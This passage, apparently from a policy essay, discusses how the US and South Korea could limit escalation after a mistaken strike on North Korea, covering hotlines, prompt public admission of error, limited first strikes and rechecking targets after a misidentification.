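A working hotline to North Korea could help before a strike, because the allies could ask whether a deployment was an exercise, though they could not fully trust the answer. It would help more afterwards. Within a minute of impact, an officer could tell the North that South Korea had fired one conventional missile at one vehicle and that no others were in the air. North Korean radar crews could check for other missiles themselves, which would make the message more believable than an apology alone.

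Admitting the mistake promptly matters more when the hotlines to North Korea are down. The allies could then publicly broadcast the facts they would have sent by hotline, in Korean, from a text they had agreed on beforehand. India took two days to admit that its missile had landed in Pakistan, and Pakistan did not retaliate, but Kim might not wait that long.

The American response to Minab is a poor model. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but almost seven months later Washington had not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, officials planned to hold back their report on the strike until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both chambers of Congress were considering rules to force its release. A government that feared lawsuits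 or losing an election might be just as slow to admit a mistake in Korea, where North Korean crews would already be on the road.

*A limited first strike* reduces both the chance of a mistake and how threatening one would look to Pyongyang. At 95 percent accuracy, the chance of at least one mistake is 23 percent with five targets and 92 percent with fifty. A single conventional weapon aimed at a remote valley, well away from Kim's homes and the nuclear command posts, also looks less like an attempt to kill him. The serious drawback is that if the attack is real, the launchers the allies leave alone can still fire.

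Damage assessment should check whether the target was what staff thought it was, as well as whether the strike destroyed it. If a drone finds plywood or a burnt bus, staff need to pause and recheck every other nomination that relied on the same sensor or database, because those may be wrong for the same reason. Commanders would have to decide before a crisis how long that pause could last, since some of the remaining targets might be real launchers close to firing.
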